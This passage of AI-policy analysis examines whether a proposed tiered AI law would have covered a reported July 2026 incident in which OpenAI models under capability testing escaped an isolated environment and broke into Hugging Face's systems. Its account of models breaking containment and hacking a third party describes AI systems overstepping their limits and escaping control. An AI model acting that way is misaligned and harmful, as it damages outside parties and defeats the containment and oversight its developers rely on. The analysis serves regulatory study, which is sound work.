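In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems (Metz, *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*). Whether a definition requiring all three properties would have covered them depends mostly on its threshold for intelligence. Hugging Face described the intruder as autonomous from end to end. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI hadn't released, and both were presumably general. They were clearly expert at hacking. They might well have met Aguirre's lower threshold, expert performance across a broad range of tasks, but probably not the higher one, top human ability at nearly everything.

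Under a sole trigger with the higher threshold, the law would not have covered the test. Under the RT-3 rules, OpenAI would have needed approval for a security plan before training the models, and a regulator could have used that plan to demand a better-isolated test environment. Strict liability would also have applied, because Aguirre's version covers operating a system as well as selling it. OpenAI would have owed Hugging Face compensation whether or not its precautions were reasonable, unless the models qualified for a safe harbour such as the one for low compute.

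The models didn't need their generality to escape. An agent equally good at hacking but useless at everything else could have escaped in the same way, and it would be in RT-2. Developers of RT-2 systems only have to register before training, and must complete the safety case and audits before deployment. Tests inside the company happen between those two stages. Lower tiers still carry duties, but none of them governs how a developer contains a system while testing it.

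Other laws don't clearly fill the gap. Breaking into a company's computers is a crime, but the offence generally requires intent, and OpenAI had asked its models to attack a test target, not Hugging Face. Aguirre could close the gap by treating hacking like virology and moving systems that are expert in it into a higher tier, even if they are narrow. Moving them up one tier from RT-1 wouldn't be enough, because only RT-3 requires a security plan before training. A simpler remedy would be to require secure test environments for any model, whatever its tier, that might be able to break out of a weak one.
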